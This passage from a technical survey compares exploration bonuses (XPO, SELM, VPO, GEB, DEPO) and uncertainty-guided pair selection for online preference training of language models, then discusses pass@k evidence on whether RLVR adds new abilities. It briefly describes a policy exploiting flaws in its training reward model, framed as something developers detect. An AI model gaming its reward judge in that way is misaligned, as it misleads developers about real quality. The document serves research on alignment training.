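DPO alone does not distinguish between the rows. The bonus favours the lower rows, so the policy will probably give the excellent response in the next round and the judge can compare it. The policy would also try the third response if it were terrible, but the judge would then reject it and the DPO loss on the new pairs would lower its probability again. The last row shows that a large α can make the policy overrate responses it has not yet tried, because the bonus keeps growing past the correct reward.

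The bonus also solves the two-response example, in which online DPO stays stuck because every pair contains the worse response twice. At β = 0.02, the log-probability of the worse response is about −0.002 under the reference model and −18.75 under the ideal policy. Both policies have the same DPO loss, so with any positive α, training selects the ideal policy after one round.

A real network can't jump between complete policies like this, because training changes it in small steps. When the policy equals the reference model, the average of log π over reference samples is at its maximum, so its slope is zero. The bonus therefore has no effect on average until training on the comparisons has moved the policy away from the reference model.

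### What the theorem promises

The guarantee for XPO depends on coverability, which is based on the best possible source of data, whereas coverage depends on the model that actually supplies the data. For any source, we can find the largest factor by which some policy under consideration makes some response more likely than the source does. Coverability is the smallest value of this factor across all possible sources. In the two-response example, choosing between the responses by coin toss keeps the factor at 2 or below, while for the reference model at β = 0.02 it is about 518.

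Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons XPO needs grows in proportion to coverability and to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted shortfall from the ideal policy. It also grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies and exponentially with the range of the rewards. Unlike the number online DPO needs, it doesn't grow exponentially as β shrinks.

The theorem has two practical weaknesses. Coverability can be as large as the number of possible responses if the candidate policies have little in common. The proof also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, but the bonus makes the loss non-convex, so training can settle in a poor local minimum. Xie and colleagues expect the minimum to become harder to find as β shrinks, when exploration matters most. Foster and colleagues later supported this concern by showing that changing the training objective alone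 can't give such guarantees with reasonable computation.

### The XPO experiment

Xie and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been through supervised fine-tuning, and ran three rounds with large batches. They compared XPO with the same loop at α = 0, and with an earlier team's model trained on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt. GSM8K tests school mathematics.

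| Model | Responses per prompt | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 |
| Online DPO | 2 | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 |
| XPO | 2 | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 |
| Earlier DPO model | 8 | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 |

XPO finished about 2 points ahead of DPO on both chat tests, after trailing slightly in the first round. Xie and colleagues warn that runs with different random seeds can differ by 3 to 4 points on these tests, so the lead could easily be chance. Generating more candidates may be a serious alternative to a bonus. The method in the last row used four times as many responses and did better than XPO on two of the three tests.

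### SELM and VPO

The other two methods also add an average log-probability to the DPO loss, but they take it over different responses.

| Method | Responses whose probability the bonus lowers |
|---|---|
| XPO | Samples from the original reference model |
| SELM | Samples from the previous round's policy, which becomes the new reference model |
| VPO | Samples from a fixed "calibration" distribution that the developer chooses |

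*Self-Exploring Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SELM. Because the reference model changes each round, SELM's exploration bonus pushes the policy away from its recent responses. In the training loop, the policy writes one new response to each UltraFeedback prompt, and the small preference model PairRM ranks it against the two responses already in the dataset. The best and worst of the three form the preference pair.

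After three rounds, SELM's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 24.3% with Zephyr, compared with 22.2% for DPO in the same loop. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the figures were 34.7% and 33.2%. The two methods were almost level after the first round, and DPO was slightly ahead with both models after the second. DPO's best Llama checkpoint came from that second round and scored 33.9%, so SELM's gain over it was under one point. The comparison is otherwise a hard test for SELM, because the team tuned the other training settings for DPO and then reused them for SELM.

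Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) introduced VPO in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*. They point out that any bonus of this kind must avoid rewarding the training process for inflating all the scores together. Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, so adding 10 points to every response's reward changes no prediction, but it raises the best achievable score by 10. VPO prevents this by requiring the average reward over the calibration distribution to be zero. The best achievable score then equals −β times the average of log(π/π_ref) over that distribution, which gives the term in the loss.

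Reversing the sign of the term gives a method for offline training. The policy then moves towards the calibration distribution, which is sensible when there will be no new judgments to correct an overly optimistic estimate.

The bound on online VPO's total shortfall over T rounds grows like √T, multiplied by exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward function's weights. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, that multiplier is about 160,000, so the bound keeps the exponential factor that XPO's bound avoids. In simulations with 10 and 50 options, VPO did slightly worse than a learner without a bonus for the first 100 rounds and better later. The simulations used β = 1 and β = 5, and in the 10-option problem the reference policy made no option more than 2.7 times as likely as another, so they leave out the rare responses that motivate the method. Cen and colleagues also report better results with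 language models, including in summarising Reddit posts.

### When the bonus cancels itself

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the theory behind these bonuses can fail to produce exploration at all. They analyse a bonus equal to the best achievable penalised reward, with nothing to fix the overall level of the rewards. Under the usual KL penalty, the calculation takes three steps:

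```
bonus                         =  β · log( sum over y of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) )
DPO's substitution for r:        exp(r(x,y)/β) = π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)
so                      bonus =  β · log( sum over y of π(y|x) )  =  β · log 1  =  0
```

The bonus is zero for every policy, so training gives the same result as plain DPO. This is another form of the inflated scores problem, because the only way to raise such a bonus is to add the same amount to every reward, which doesn't change the policy.

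Some developers replace the KL penalty with another measure of the distance between the policy and the reference model. The bonus then doesn't vanish, but it is largest when the two are equal, so it pulls the policy back towards the reference model. With forward KL, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's, the bonus becomes the average of log(π/π_ref) over reference samples. Training raises this average, whereas XPO lowers it. Li and colleagues sometimes say that ordinary KL also causes this pull, but their proof for that case shows only that the bonus vanishes.

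Li and colleagues attribute the faulty formulation to SELM and VPO, but both methods adjust it in a way that stops the terms from cancelling. SELM subtracts the average reward of the reference model's responses, and VPO fixes the average reward over the calibration distribution. In an appendix, Li and colleagues accept that the losses used in practice work, but object that the adjustments don't carry over to other penalties. They also point out that VPO's implementation replaces the calibration distribution with rejected responses, whose average reward needn't be zero.

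The cancellation proof does not cover XPO, because XPO's bonus is derived differently. Li and colleagues treat the XPO loss as a valid special case of their framework. Their criticism therefore corrects a simplified account of these bonuses and is a warning to anyone changing the penalty, but it gives no reason to abandon XPO.

### The proposed repair

Li and colleagues require a bonus to raise a response's probability more strongly the rarer that response is under the reference model. Their general exploratory bonus (GEB) meets this condition by making the reward inside the bonus depend on the reference model, which offsets the penalty's pull toward that model. With a KL penalty, one version of the bonus lowers π(y|x) on sampled responses, another raises 1/π(y|x), and a third uses arctanh(1 − π). The condition concerns only the direction of the push and, unlike the theorem for XPO, does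 not establish how many comparisons the policy needs to find a good response.

They trained two models for three rounds with each method. The table shows win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts under the KL penalty. The reward model that supplied the training labels also scored these comparisons.

| Method | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
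| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

Each older method beat DPO on one model at most. In five repeated runs, the GEB versions averaged 2 to 3 points above DPO with Mistral and 1 to 2 points above it with Llama, and most differences were statistically significant. Li and colleagues didn't repeat the runs for SELM, XPO and VPO, so the ranking among the bonuses is uncertain. They also reported the best of several bonus strengths, an advantage DPO didn't have because it has no bonus to tune. On AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4, the three GEB versions scored 24.9%, 26.1% and 28.3%, compared with 25.7% for DPO.

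The gains were larger on difficult mathematics. The team took about 17,000 problems and removed those that Qwen2.5-7B solved within two attempts, leaving 12,000. A program checked the answers. The scores below show the percentage of test problems each model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Test | DPO | GEB, three versions |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 89.8 | 92.8–93.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8 | 64.6–65.8 |
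| AIME 2025 | 23.2 | 28.2–29.5 |

This is the best evidence here that a bonus helps when good responses are uncommon. But the filter was fairly weak. A problem the model solves 30% of the time has a 49% chance of passing the filter because the model fails both attempts, so many of the correct answers may have been only moderately rare.

### Using past comparisons to decide where to explore

XPO's bonus pushes the model in the same way whether the judge has seen many similar comparisons or none. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) also point out that a bonus is usually defined in theory as an average over what the current policy would write, but developers estimate it from old pairs that cover few possible responses. A kind of response that wrongly loses a few early comparisons can then become too rare for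 later judgments to correct the mistake.

Their method, DEPO, keeps a record of which kinds of comparison the judge has already made. It runs each response through the frozen reference model, averages the internal activations in the last layer, and compresses them to 512 numbers. The difference between two responses' numbers is a vector ψ that describes the comparison. A matrix V accumulates these vectors, and the uncertainty of a new comparison is

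```
V = λ · I + sum of ψ_s ψ_sᵀ over past comparisons
b = γ · √( ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ )
```

Here I is the identity matrix, λ is a small starting value and γ sets the scale. If λ = 1 and ψ has length one, a comparison unlike any before it has an uncertainty of γ. The uncertainty falls to γ/2 after three comparisons in the same direction and to γ/10 after 99. DEPO adds b to the policy's implied reward inside the bonus.

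The team compared DEPO with DPO, XPO and POPO. POPO, a 2025 method, has a similar bonus to DEPO's but keeps no record of past comparisons. The chat figures are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after three rounds. The code figures are the percentages of LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved on its first attempt, after training on pairs labelled by running the programs.

| Method | AlpacaEval | Win rate under the training judge | Code, easy | Code, medium | Code, hard |
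|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36.1 | 72.5 | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 38.2 | 72.9 | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| POPO | 40.1 | 73.2 | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 74.1 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

DEPO came first in every column, and its comparisons were spread more evenly across the 512 dimensions. It is less clear that the record of past comparisons caused the gain. The team scales the uncertainty b to a typical value of 0.02, then passes it through the logistic function. In the published loss, a b of that size changes a response's weight in an update by at most 2%. Unusual comparisons have a larger b, but the team reports no run that removes only b. The closest substitute for that run is the comparison with POPO, which DEPO beats by only about a point on chat.

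XPO's theory calls for drawing the second response from the reference model, but drawing both responses from the current policy worked better in the same experiments. It gave a win rate of 92.5% on AlpacaEval prompts, again under the training judge. Drawing one response from the previous policy and one from the reference model gave 91.7%, with a much lower average reward. After the first round, the reference model's response is often easy to beat, so the policy learns little from the comparison. Sampling from the reference model protects against a rare failure to explore, but ordinary benchmarks may never test for that failure.

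### Other penalties and constraints

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends exploration to a broad family of penalties that includes KL. Its first algorithm adds an explicit uncertainty bonus to the learned reward, and the algorithm's total shortfall grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Calculating the bonus requires solving a difficult optimisation problem in every round.

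The second algorithm avoids this by sampling the responses whose probabilities would change most if the learned reward were slightly wrong. With a KL penalty, those are the responses the policy already favours, so the method helps mainly with other penalties. The team tested both algorithms only in simulations with 10 possible responses. The second did better than the first, and greedy sampling was competitive with both.

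In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026) add exploration bonuses to DPO-style training that caps the average harm of responses. They prove guarantees that don't depend on the coverage of the initial data.

### Choosing the size of the bonus

The right α depends on the form of the bonus, so its value alone means little. Li and colleagues recommend comparing the size of the bonus term with the size of the main loss. In their runs, performance was stable when the bonus term was between a millionth and a hundredth the size of the main loss. Larger bonuses interfered with learning from the comparisons, and smaller ones gave the same results as DPO. A term a millionth the size of the main loss seems unlikely to steer training, so some of the apparent benefit at the low end of this range may be noise.

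In the DEPO experiments, the best bonus size gave a win rate of 74.1% under the training judge. Doubling the bonus lowered the win rate to 72.4%, and dividing it by ten lowered it to 72.2%, both about the same as DPO's 72.5%. A developer should therefore tune the loop without a bonus first, then try a few ratios between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred. Each setting needs more than one run, because the expected gain is no larger than the usual difference between runs.

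Applying the bonus only to rejected responses is a sensible default, because otherwise the bonus also lowers the probability of responses the judge preferred. This restriction helped in all nine of Li and colleagues' comparisons, by 0.1 to 2.6 points.

The bonus takes almost no extra computation, since DPO already calculates the log-probabilities it uses. DEPO also has to store and update a 512-by-512 matrix, which takes about 2 MB. Most of the extra compute goes to tuning α, because each value tried needs a full training run. That compute could instead be used to generate more candidates per prompt.

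### Telling useful novelty from incoherent text

Most responses that a language model rarely gives are rare because they are bad. A bonus for unfamiliar responses rewards garbled text as well as original proofs, so the judge has to tell them apart. Reward models tend to misjudge unfamiliar responses, so optimism can speed up over-optimisation by leading the policy to the reward model's errors. Optimism is safer when a program checks the answers or the developer updates the reward model every round.

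A developer can check whether the policy is exploring by measuring how probable its new responses are under the reference model, averaged per token so that length doesn't distort the result. In Li and colleagues' runs, the bonus shifted responses towards lower probabilities but barely changed the variety of wording. With DPO, 84.2% of four-word sequences were distinct, compared with 84.2% to 84.5% for the three versions of GEB.

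An unlikely response may be novel or just nonsense. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate responses from 0 (fully coherent) to 3 (complete nonsense). DPO's responses averaged 1.24, and those from the three versions with the bonus averaged 1.08, 1.19 and 1.32, so the bonus did not make the text noticeably less coherent.

A more informative check would compare unusual responses with typical ones to the same prompts, using a judge not used in training. If the unusual responses win a fair share, exploration is finding something useful. If they lose nearly every comparison, the exploration bonus is too large. If they win under the training judge but lose under the independent one, the policy is probably exploiting a flaw in the training judge, which the developer should fix before exploring further.

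## Asking for judgments where the reward model is uncertain

A developer can sample responses as usual and choose more carefully which pairs to have judged, rather than use an exploration bonus to change what the policy writes. For each prompt, the policy generates several candidates, and a selection rule picks the pair whose judgment would be most informative for the reward model. Only that pair goes to the judge. This method is most useful when people supply the judgments. The reward model can learn more from the sampled responses this way, but the method can't find responses that sampling never produces.

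### Two reasons for a 50% prediction

A reward model may give two responses an equal chance of winning because people are split over them, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. Further judgments will then only confirm the split. The model may also do so because it has learned from too few similar comparisons, which is called epistemic uncertainty, and further judgments would then settle which response people prefer.

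A single reward model's prediction doesn't distinguish the two, but an ensemble's predictions can. Suppose we train five reward models on the same comparisons, each from different random initial weights. The table shows each model's predicted probability that a judge will prefer the first response in a pair.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
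| Pair A | 48% | 49% | 50% | 51% | 52% | 50% | 0.0002 |
| Pair B | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 50% | 0.08 |

For any pair, the total uncertainty about the judge's next choice splits into two parts. Writing p for one model's probability and p̄ for the average,

```
p̄ · (1 − p̄)  =  average of p · (1 − p)  +  variance of p

Pair A:  0.25  =  0.2498  +  0.0002
Pair B:  0.25  =  0.17    +  0.08
```

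The variance is the part of the uncertainty that more data could remove. Suppose the judge now prefers the first response in each pair, and the developer reweights the five models by the probability each gave to that choice. The average prediction rises from 50% to 66% for pair B but only to 50.04% for pair A, so the judgment on pair A adds almost no information.

The variance of the scores would be a worse guide than the variance of the probabilities. If one model scores a response 5 points above its rival and another scores it 8 points above, their margins differ, but both give the response more than a 99% chance of winning. A judgment on that pair would add very little information.

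### Improving the reward model alone

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea without changing the language model. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, generated 100 candidates for each prompt, and a selection rule chose two of them for judgment. The reward model consisted of ten small networks, or heads, that each took Gemini Nano's final internal activations as input. The researchers updated the heads after every 32 judgments. To measure progress, they generated 100 new Gemini Nano responses to each test prompt, kept the one with the highest predicted reward, and compared it with an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

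A larger reward model, built on Gemini Pro, simulated the human judges. It sampled each choice from the Bradley–Terry probability and gave the same answer to a repeated question only about 62% of the time, roughly as often as a judge who chooses one of the two responses with 75% probability. Much of the uncertainty in this experiment therefore came from randomness in the choices, which more data cannot remove.

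The team compared four ways of choosing the pair:

| Rule | How it chooses two of the candidates |
|---|---|
| Passive | At random |
| Boltzmann | Favours high scores from a single reward model |
| Infomax | Takes the pair with the largest variance in predicted preference |
| Double Thompson sampling | Picks a head at random and takes its favourite, then repeats this until it has a different response |

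Double Thompson sampling did best, needing about a tenth as many judgments to match the level passive selection reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind, probably because it asks for judgments on any uncertain response, even one that earlier judgments have shown to be poor. Double Thompson sampling selects only responses that at least one head scores highest, except in the rare cases where repeated draws keep giving the same response.

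One test prompt illustrates why estimating uncertainty helps. The simulated judge preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. The single reward model used for Boltzmann selection came to rate the other response higher and kept doing so. The ensemble's average prediction was also wrong at times, but its range of predictions always included the right answer, and the average was correct again after 40,000 judgments.

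All four curves levelled off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the reward model's heads, but the frozen policy also limits the results, since the best of 100 responses can be no better than what Gemini Nano writes.

### Updating both models after every 64 judgments

Two years later, much of the same team removed that limit in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) by training the reward model and the policy together. The policy started as a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after supervised fine-tuning, and trained on 200,000 prompts from an internal Google collection, including writing, coding, mathematics and summarisation. Each prompt received one judgment from a simulated judge, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback.

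They compared four procedures, tuning each one separately:

| Procedure | Model that writes the responses | When training happens | Pair sent for judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Once, after all the judgments | Random |
| Periodic | Latest policy | After every 25,600 judgments, from scratch on all the data so far | Random |
| Online | Current policy | After every 64 judgments | Random two of 16 candidates |
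| Uncertainty-guided | Current policy | After every 64 judgments | The two of 16 with the largest variance |

All four used a reward model. In the uncertainty-guided procedure, that model had a main head, which supplied the scores for training the policy, and an ensemble of 100 more heads, which only measured uncertainty. Each member of the ensemble adds the output of a small network with fixed random weights to the output of a network that learns from the judgments. Where there are plenty of judgments, the learning network can compensate for the random one. Where there are few, the random networks make the members' predictions differ, so the variance is high for unfamiliar pairs.

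Comparing all 120 possible pairs takes little extra compute, because the heads add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

The selected pairs look sensible. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. No judge could usefully rank the pair with the smallest variance, "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the largest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

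This is the infomax rule, which had fallen behind in the 2024 experiment. Asghari and colleagues don't explain why it now worked so well. A plausible reason is that the policy was improving, so its 16 candidates included fewer responses already known to be bad, and fewer judgments went to resolving irrelevant uncertainty.

The team also trained the policy on responses beyond the judged pairs. For each of the 64 prompts, they added the candidates with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. They then drew 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts and trained on the two highest and two lowest, without asking for any judgments. They therefore generated 32 responses for each judgment. This approach let the team choose pairs to judge for the information they would provide, while choosing the policy's additional training responses for a clear contrast in predicted reward.

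### A small push that prevented collapse

Earlier versions of the online procedure improved for a while and then got sharply worse. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave a weaker policy. Asghari and colleagues fixed it by adding a small positive number, ε, to the weight on every response:

```
weight on a response = P(it beats the other response) − ½ + ε
```

This weight acts as the advantage in a policy-gradient update. The paper calls ε an "affirmative nudge" but doesn't give its size. If ε were 0.05 and the reward model gave one response a 70% chance of winning, the nudge would change the two responses' weights from +0.20 and −0.20 to +0.25 and −0.15. Training would then reinforce the better response more than it suppresses the worse one.

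This may work because the team chose each token of a candidate from only the five most likely. Raising the probability of such candidates takes probability away from less likely tokens, which may stop the text from degenerating. If the responses were an exact random sample from the policy, adding the same number to every weight would make no difference on average, because probabilities have to add up to one. A separate penalty also kept the policy close to a moving average of its own recent versions.

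The team also tried updating the policy directly from the judgments, with no reward model. The best of these versions did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the online procedure with a reward model. This is consistent with the earlier evidence for a separate judge.

### A measured tenfold gain and a projected thousandfold one

The uncertainty-guided procedure used fewer than 20,000 judgments to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. At a minute per judgment, that saves people about 3,000 hours.

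This tenfold gain comes from the whole procedure, not just the choice of pairs, because the offline policy also lacked fresh responses, frequent updates and the nudge. The online procedure had all three, so it is the fair baseline for testing uncertainty-guided selection. Selection gave a further large improvement over it, but Asghari and colleagues show this only as a curve and don't say how many judgments it saved.

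They also project that one million judgments would do the work of a billion offline ones, a thousandfold gain. Nobody has run either experiment. The projection comes from fitting a curve to each procedure's results:

```
win rate after n judgments = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)
```

The constants a and b differ between procedures. If both curves hold, the number of offline judgments needed to match n uncertainty-guided ones grows as a power of n. If the reported gains at 20,000 and one million judgments are exact, that power is about 2.2. If the power were 1.8, the gain at one million would be about 230-fold instead of 1,000-fold. If the power were 1, the gain would stay tenfold. The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times as many judgments as the team used.

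The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%. That is unlikely, because the starting model already gives the short correct answer to some prompts, so even the best possible response can only tie. Once either curve starts to level off, the projection fails. The thousandfold figure is a speculative extrapolation from the two curves, unlike the tenfold figure, which is an experimental result.

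Even the measured gain depends on a simulated judge. The Gemini-based reward model both supplied the training judgments and computed the win rates, so the experiment measures how quickly a policy learns to write answers that score well under that model. The simulated choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule exactly, and the trained reward model is based on the same rule. People, by contrast, get tired, misread long answers and disagree in ways that depend on who they are. If the pairs with the largest variance are also hardest for people to compare, real judgments on them will be less reliable than simulated ones.

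Other teams can't easily check the result either, because the prompts are internal and Asghari and colleagues write that they don't intend to give enough detail to reproduce the work.

### Thompson sampling while the policy learns

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, had already combined an ensemble with a changing policy, and they released their code. Their method, SEA, picks one reward head at random and selects the policy's candidate that this head scores highest. It pairs this response with the candidate whose comparison with it has the largest variance. The pair therefore includes a response that is probably good, while still making the judgment informative.

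SEA was tested on Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which were trained to summarise Reddit posts with a reward model as the judge. It needed between a half and a fifth as many judgments as ordinary online DPO to reach the same win rates. Comparing SEA with online DPO isolates the effect of active exploration better than comparing it with offline training, although SEA also trained the policy on extra pairs labelled by its own reward heads. SEA outperformed ordinary online training at all three sizes and with all three losses tested. XPO gave a small improvement at 1 billion parameters and none at the larger sizes. With GPT-4o-mini as a noisier judge, the curves fluctuated more, but SEA still performed best.

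Liu and colleagues also found that the best rule depends on who is judging. When the judges are users of a live product, both responses they see should be good, and double Thompson sampling produced the best ones. When the developer pays annotators, only the final policy matters, and SEA's mixed rule did best, followed by pure uncertainty. Double Thompson sampling came last. It tends to pair two similarly good responses, which produce only a weak DPO update.

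A version that kept the policy frozen, as Dwaracherla and colleagues had done, stopped improving once its reward model had converged.

### Measuring uncertainty without a reward model

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) estimates uncertainty from the policy's gradients instead of an ensemble. A response's gradient shows how training on that response would change the policy's parameters. For each pair, the method subtracts one response's gradient from the other's, then measures how far the difference points in directions that earlier judged pairs haven't covered. DEPO uses the same formula for its record of past comparisons, but with internal activations instead of gradients.

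In each round, the policy wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 pairs, and the method chose 50 of them for judgment. It updated its record after every choice to avoid choosing 50 versions of the same comparison. Full gradients are too large to store, so the team computed them for a small set of added parameters and compressed each one to 8,192 numbers. They also scaled all gradients to the same magnitude, because long responses tend to produce smaller gradients and the method would otherwise have favoured short responses.

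Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO with Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on summaries and long answers to questions. With the same number of judgments, ActiveDPO generally reached higher average rewards than random selection and two earlier methods. They plot the gains as curves but don't state how many judgments the method saved. In one of the Llama-2 tests, the methods finished with about the same reward, and Lin and colleagues expect the differences to shrink with larger models and noisier data. As in the Gemma experiment, the same reward model supplied both the judgments and the scores. The theorem behind the method covers simple fully connected networks and has not been proved for language models.

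Another experiment supports choosing pairs to suit the policy being trained. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B, each on a different half of a dataset, then trained both copies on each of three sets of comparisons. The set that gave one copy its best win rate gave the other its worst.

### When an informative pair is a bad training pair

In other experiments, uncertainty-guided selection did worse than random selection. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open models answer each prompt, used an ensemble to choose two of the answers, and had a large language model judge them. They used each resulting dataset to train a new reward model and, separately, an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO. The table shows the gains in percentage points over the starting model.

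| Rule for choosing the pair | Policy, average of four tests | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Best against worst of all 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Reversed double Thompson sampling | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Infomax was about as good as random selection for the reward model but clearly worse for the policy. The last two rules are new and select pairs with a wide gap in quality. Reversed double Thompson sampling pairs the answer one head scores highest with the answer another head scores lowest, while DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap that is plausible under the ensemble. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 judged pairs gave a better policy than 60,000 random ones. Comparing the best with the worst of all 30 answers worked nearly as well, but the judge had to score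 every answer.

DPO explains much of the conflict with the Gemma result. In DPO, the judged pair also trains the policy, so it has to be both informative and high-contrast. Asghari and colleagues instead used the judged pairs to train the reward model, which then picked high-contrast pairs for training the policy.

The negative result in *Random Is Hard to Beat* is narrower. Its selection rule has no ensemble or other way to distinguish a lack of data from a real split in opinion. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model had a 66% win rate on harmlessness using the rule, compared with 85% using random pairs. Each cycle also took 181 seconds instead of 9. The extra time would be acceptable if people were supplying the judgments and the rule greatly reduced the number needed, but here it did not reduce the number at all.

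Uncertainty-guided selection is therefore most promising for a developer who pays people for judgments and trains a separate reward model. The developer should send the uncertain pairs to the judges and train the policy on pairs with a wide predicted gap. If the loop uses DPO directly on the judged pairs, it is better to select pairs with a wide gap for judging. When the judge is a program or an inexpensive model, judging more random pairs may work as well with less engineering.

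Before relying on an ensemble, a developer should check that its variance reflects real uncertainty. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that their ensemble predicted single judgments no better than one reward model did, but predicted combinations of judgments much better. For pair B in the earlier example, a single model at 50% gives a 25% chance that two judges will both prefer the first response. The ensemble gives 33%, because one judgment for the first response makes another more likely. If an ensemble predicts combinations of held-out judgments no better than a single model does, its variance is mostly noise, and using it to choose pairs is little better than choosing at random and takes more compute.

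## Whether training yields responses the starting model could not give

Exploration bonuses and better-chosen judgments both help online training make use of rare responses. Researchers disagree about whether training can also produce responses the starting model could not give, partly because a "new" response can mean one that was impossible for the starting model, one so rare that no practical number of samples would include it, or one that is new to people.

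A response is rarely strictly impossible for the starting model, because a language model assigns every text some probability unless the developer samples with a cut-off such as top-p. It is more useful to ask how rare the response was before training. A response the starting model could already produce may still be new to people. For example, the model might write an unknown proof once in a million samples, and training that made the proof common would give people a new result.

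Making familiar steps more reliable can also let a model reach results that it almost never reached before. Suppose an argument takes 50 steps and the starting model gets each one right half the time. It completes the argument about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 99%, about 60% of attempts succeed.

AI systems have found new results. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, mention work on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. But we cannot tell from such a result which stage of training made it possible, or how much it depended on search at the time of use.

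### Telling rare responses from absent ones

Researchers study rarity mostly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check every answer. Reinforcement learning with such a program as the judge is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

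```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

Suppose a test has two problems. The starting model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 1%. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to 0.01%.

| Attempts (k) | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 45.0% |
| 8 | 45.5% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 73.7% | 50.3% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 51.3% |

The trained model scores four times as high as the starting model when each gets one attempt per problem, but it scores well below the starting model when each gets 64, because it has almost stopped solving the second problem. A trained model that still scores higher with many attempts is solving problems that the starting model solves very rarely, if at all.

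The measure can't prove that a success rate is zero. If a model fails 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% (at 95% confidence). After 16,384 failures, the limit is about 0.02%.

Testing a model with only one attempt per problem can make a training gain look like a new ability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, when it always chose the most likely next token. With random sampling, the starting model already solved 23.5% of them in one attempt, 91% within 16 attempts and all 29 within 64.

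### The dispute of 2025

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made pass@k central to the debate. They compared Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with versions trained with RLVR. On six mathematics tests, the trained models did better with one attempt (k = 1), but the starting models caught up at tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128. Tests of programming and visual reasoning showed the same pattern.

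A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the starting model's correct answers to the hardest problems. Of the 25 problems on the school mathematics test GSM8K that the model solved in less than 5% of its attempts, 24 had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The same was true of five of six problems on the competition test AIME 2024. Guessing also can't explain the programming results, since a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

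Distillation, in which a model learns from text written by a stronger one, showed a different pattern. A 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning stayed well ahead of its starting model throughout the curve. The stronger model had supplied solutions that the smaller one rarely wrote on its own.

A second 2025 project, ProRL, argued that RLVR can teach a model to give responses the starting model could not if training lasts longer. Its developers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, and used a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model to keep it exploring. They attributed the earlier negative results to a focus on areas such as mathematics, where the starting models were already well trained, and reported larger gains elsewhere.

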